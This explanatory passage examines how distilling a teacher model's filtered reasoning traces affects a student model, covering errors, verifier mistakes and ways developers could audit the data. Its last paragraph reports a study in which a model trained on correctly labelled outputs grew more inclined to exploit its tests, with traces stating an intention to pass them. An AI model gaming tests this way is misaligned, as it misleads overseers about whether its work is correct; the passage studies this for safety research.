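The third column covers the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation. In one example, the distilled version chose the right option but confused a kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it.

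The teacher's steps had fewer errors than either student's, so the student probably didn't copy most of these errors from the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to support each claim. Removing the traces written with the answer in view and retraining the student reduced the increase by about a quarter. But if this student became the next teacher and its traces were filtered by final answer, many of the faulty steps would pass.

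The exact rates depend on the judge, and one false claim makes a whole step count as wrong. With other judges and prompts, the increase ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 points. Larger Qwen students showed smaller increases. On a science test with short explanations, errors didn't rise, and a weaker student, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after distillation. The teacher wrote without its extended thinking mode, so the result may not apply to long, self-correcting traces. The audit had no student trained on unfiltered traces, so it can't show whether the answer filter helped or hurt.

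### What a student's developer can't inspect

Moving the answer check also hides its mistakes from the student's developer, who usually has the accepted traces but not the verifier, the rejected attempts or the reference answers. If every trace starts with "Certainly", the developer can't tell from the traces alone whether the cause is an editor's taste, as with the conversational voice DeepSeek gave its cold-start traces, or a faulty verifier.

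Rechecking a sample of the accepted traces would answer part of the question. In the example above, a sample of 200 would contain about seven wrong traces, enough to estimate that between about 1.5 and 7 per cent of the file is wrong. To recheck them, the developer would again need ground truth from a trustworthy source. The sample would also include none of the 60 correct traces that the verifier rejected. If the teacher's developer released the rejected attempts, a sample of 200 would contain about 27 correct ones, and comparing them with the accepted traces would show which formats the verifier had excluded.

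Other records would expose other mistakes:

- With the verifier's code and settings, an outsider could repeat Xin's test, which needs only ordinary processors.
- With the reference answers, they could look for problems where the teacher's attempts agree with one another but not with the key.
- With the programming tests, they could use Zhang's method of sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running stronger tests on those that pass. The tasks this flagged were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a correlation of 0.80).

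Rechecking only the answers would still miss habits in traces that reach correct answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and co-authors trained a model on outputs with perfectly labelled outcomes, and it still became more inclined to exploit its tests. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass the tests. A developer could find such passages by reading the traces, but would also need the teacher's attempts from its own training, and the reward for each, to learn whether a verifier's mistakes had caused them.
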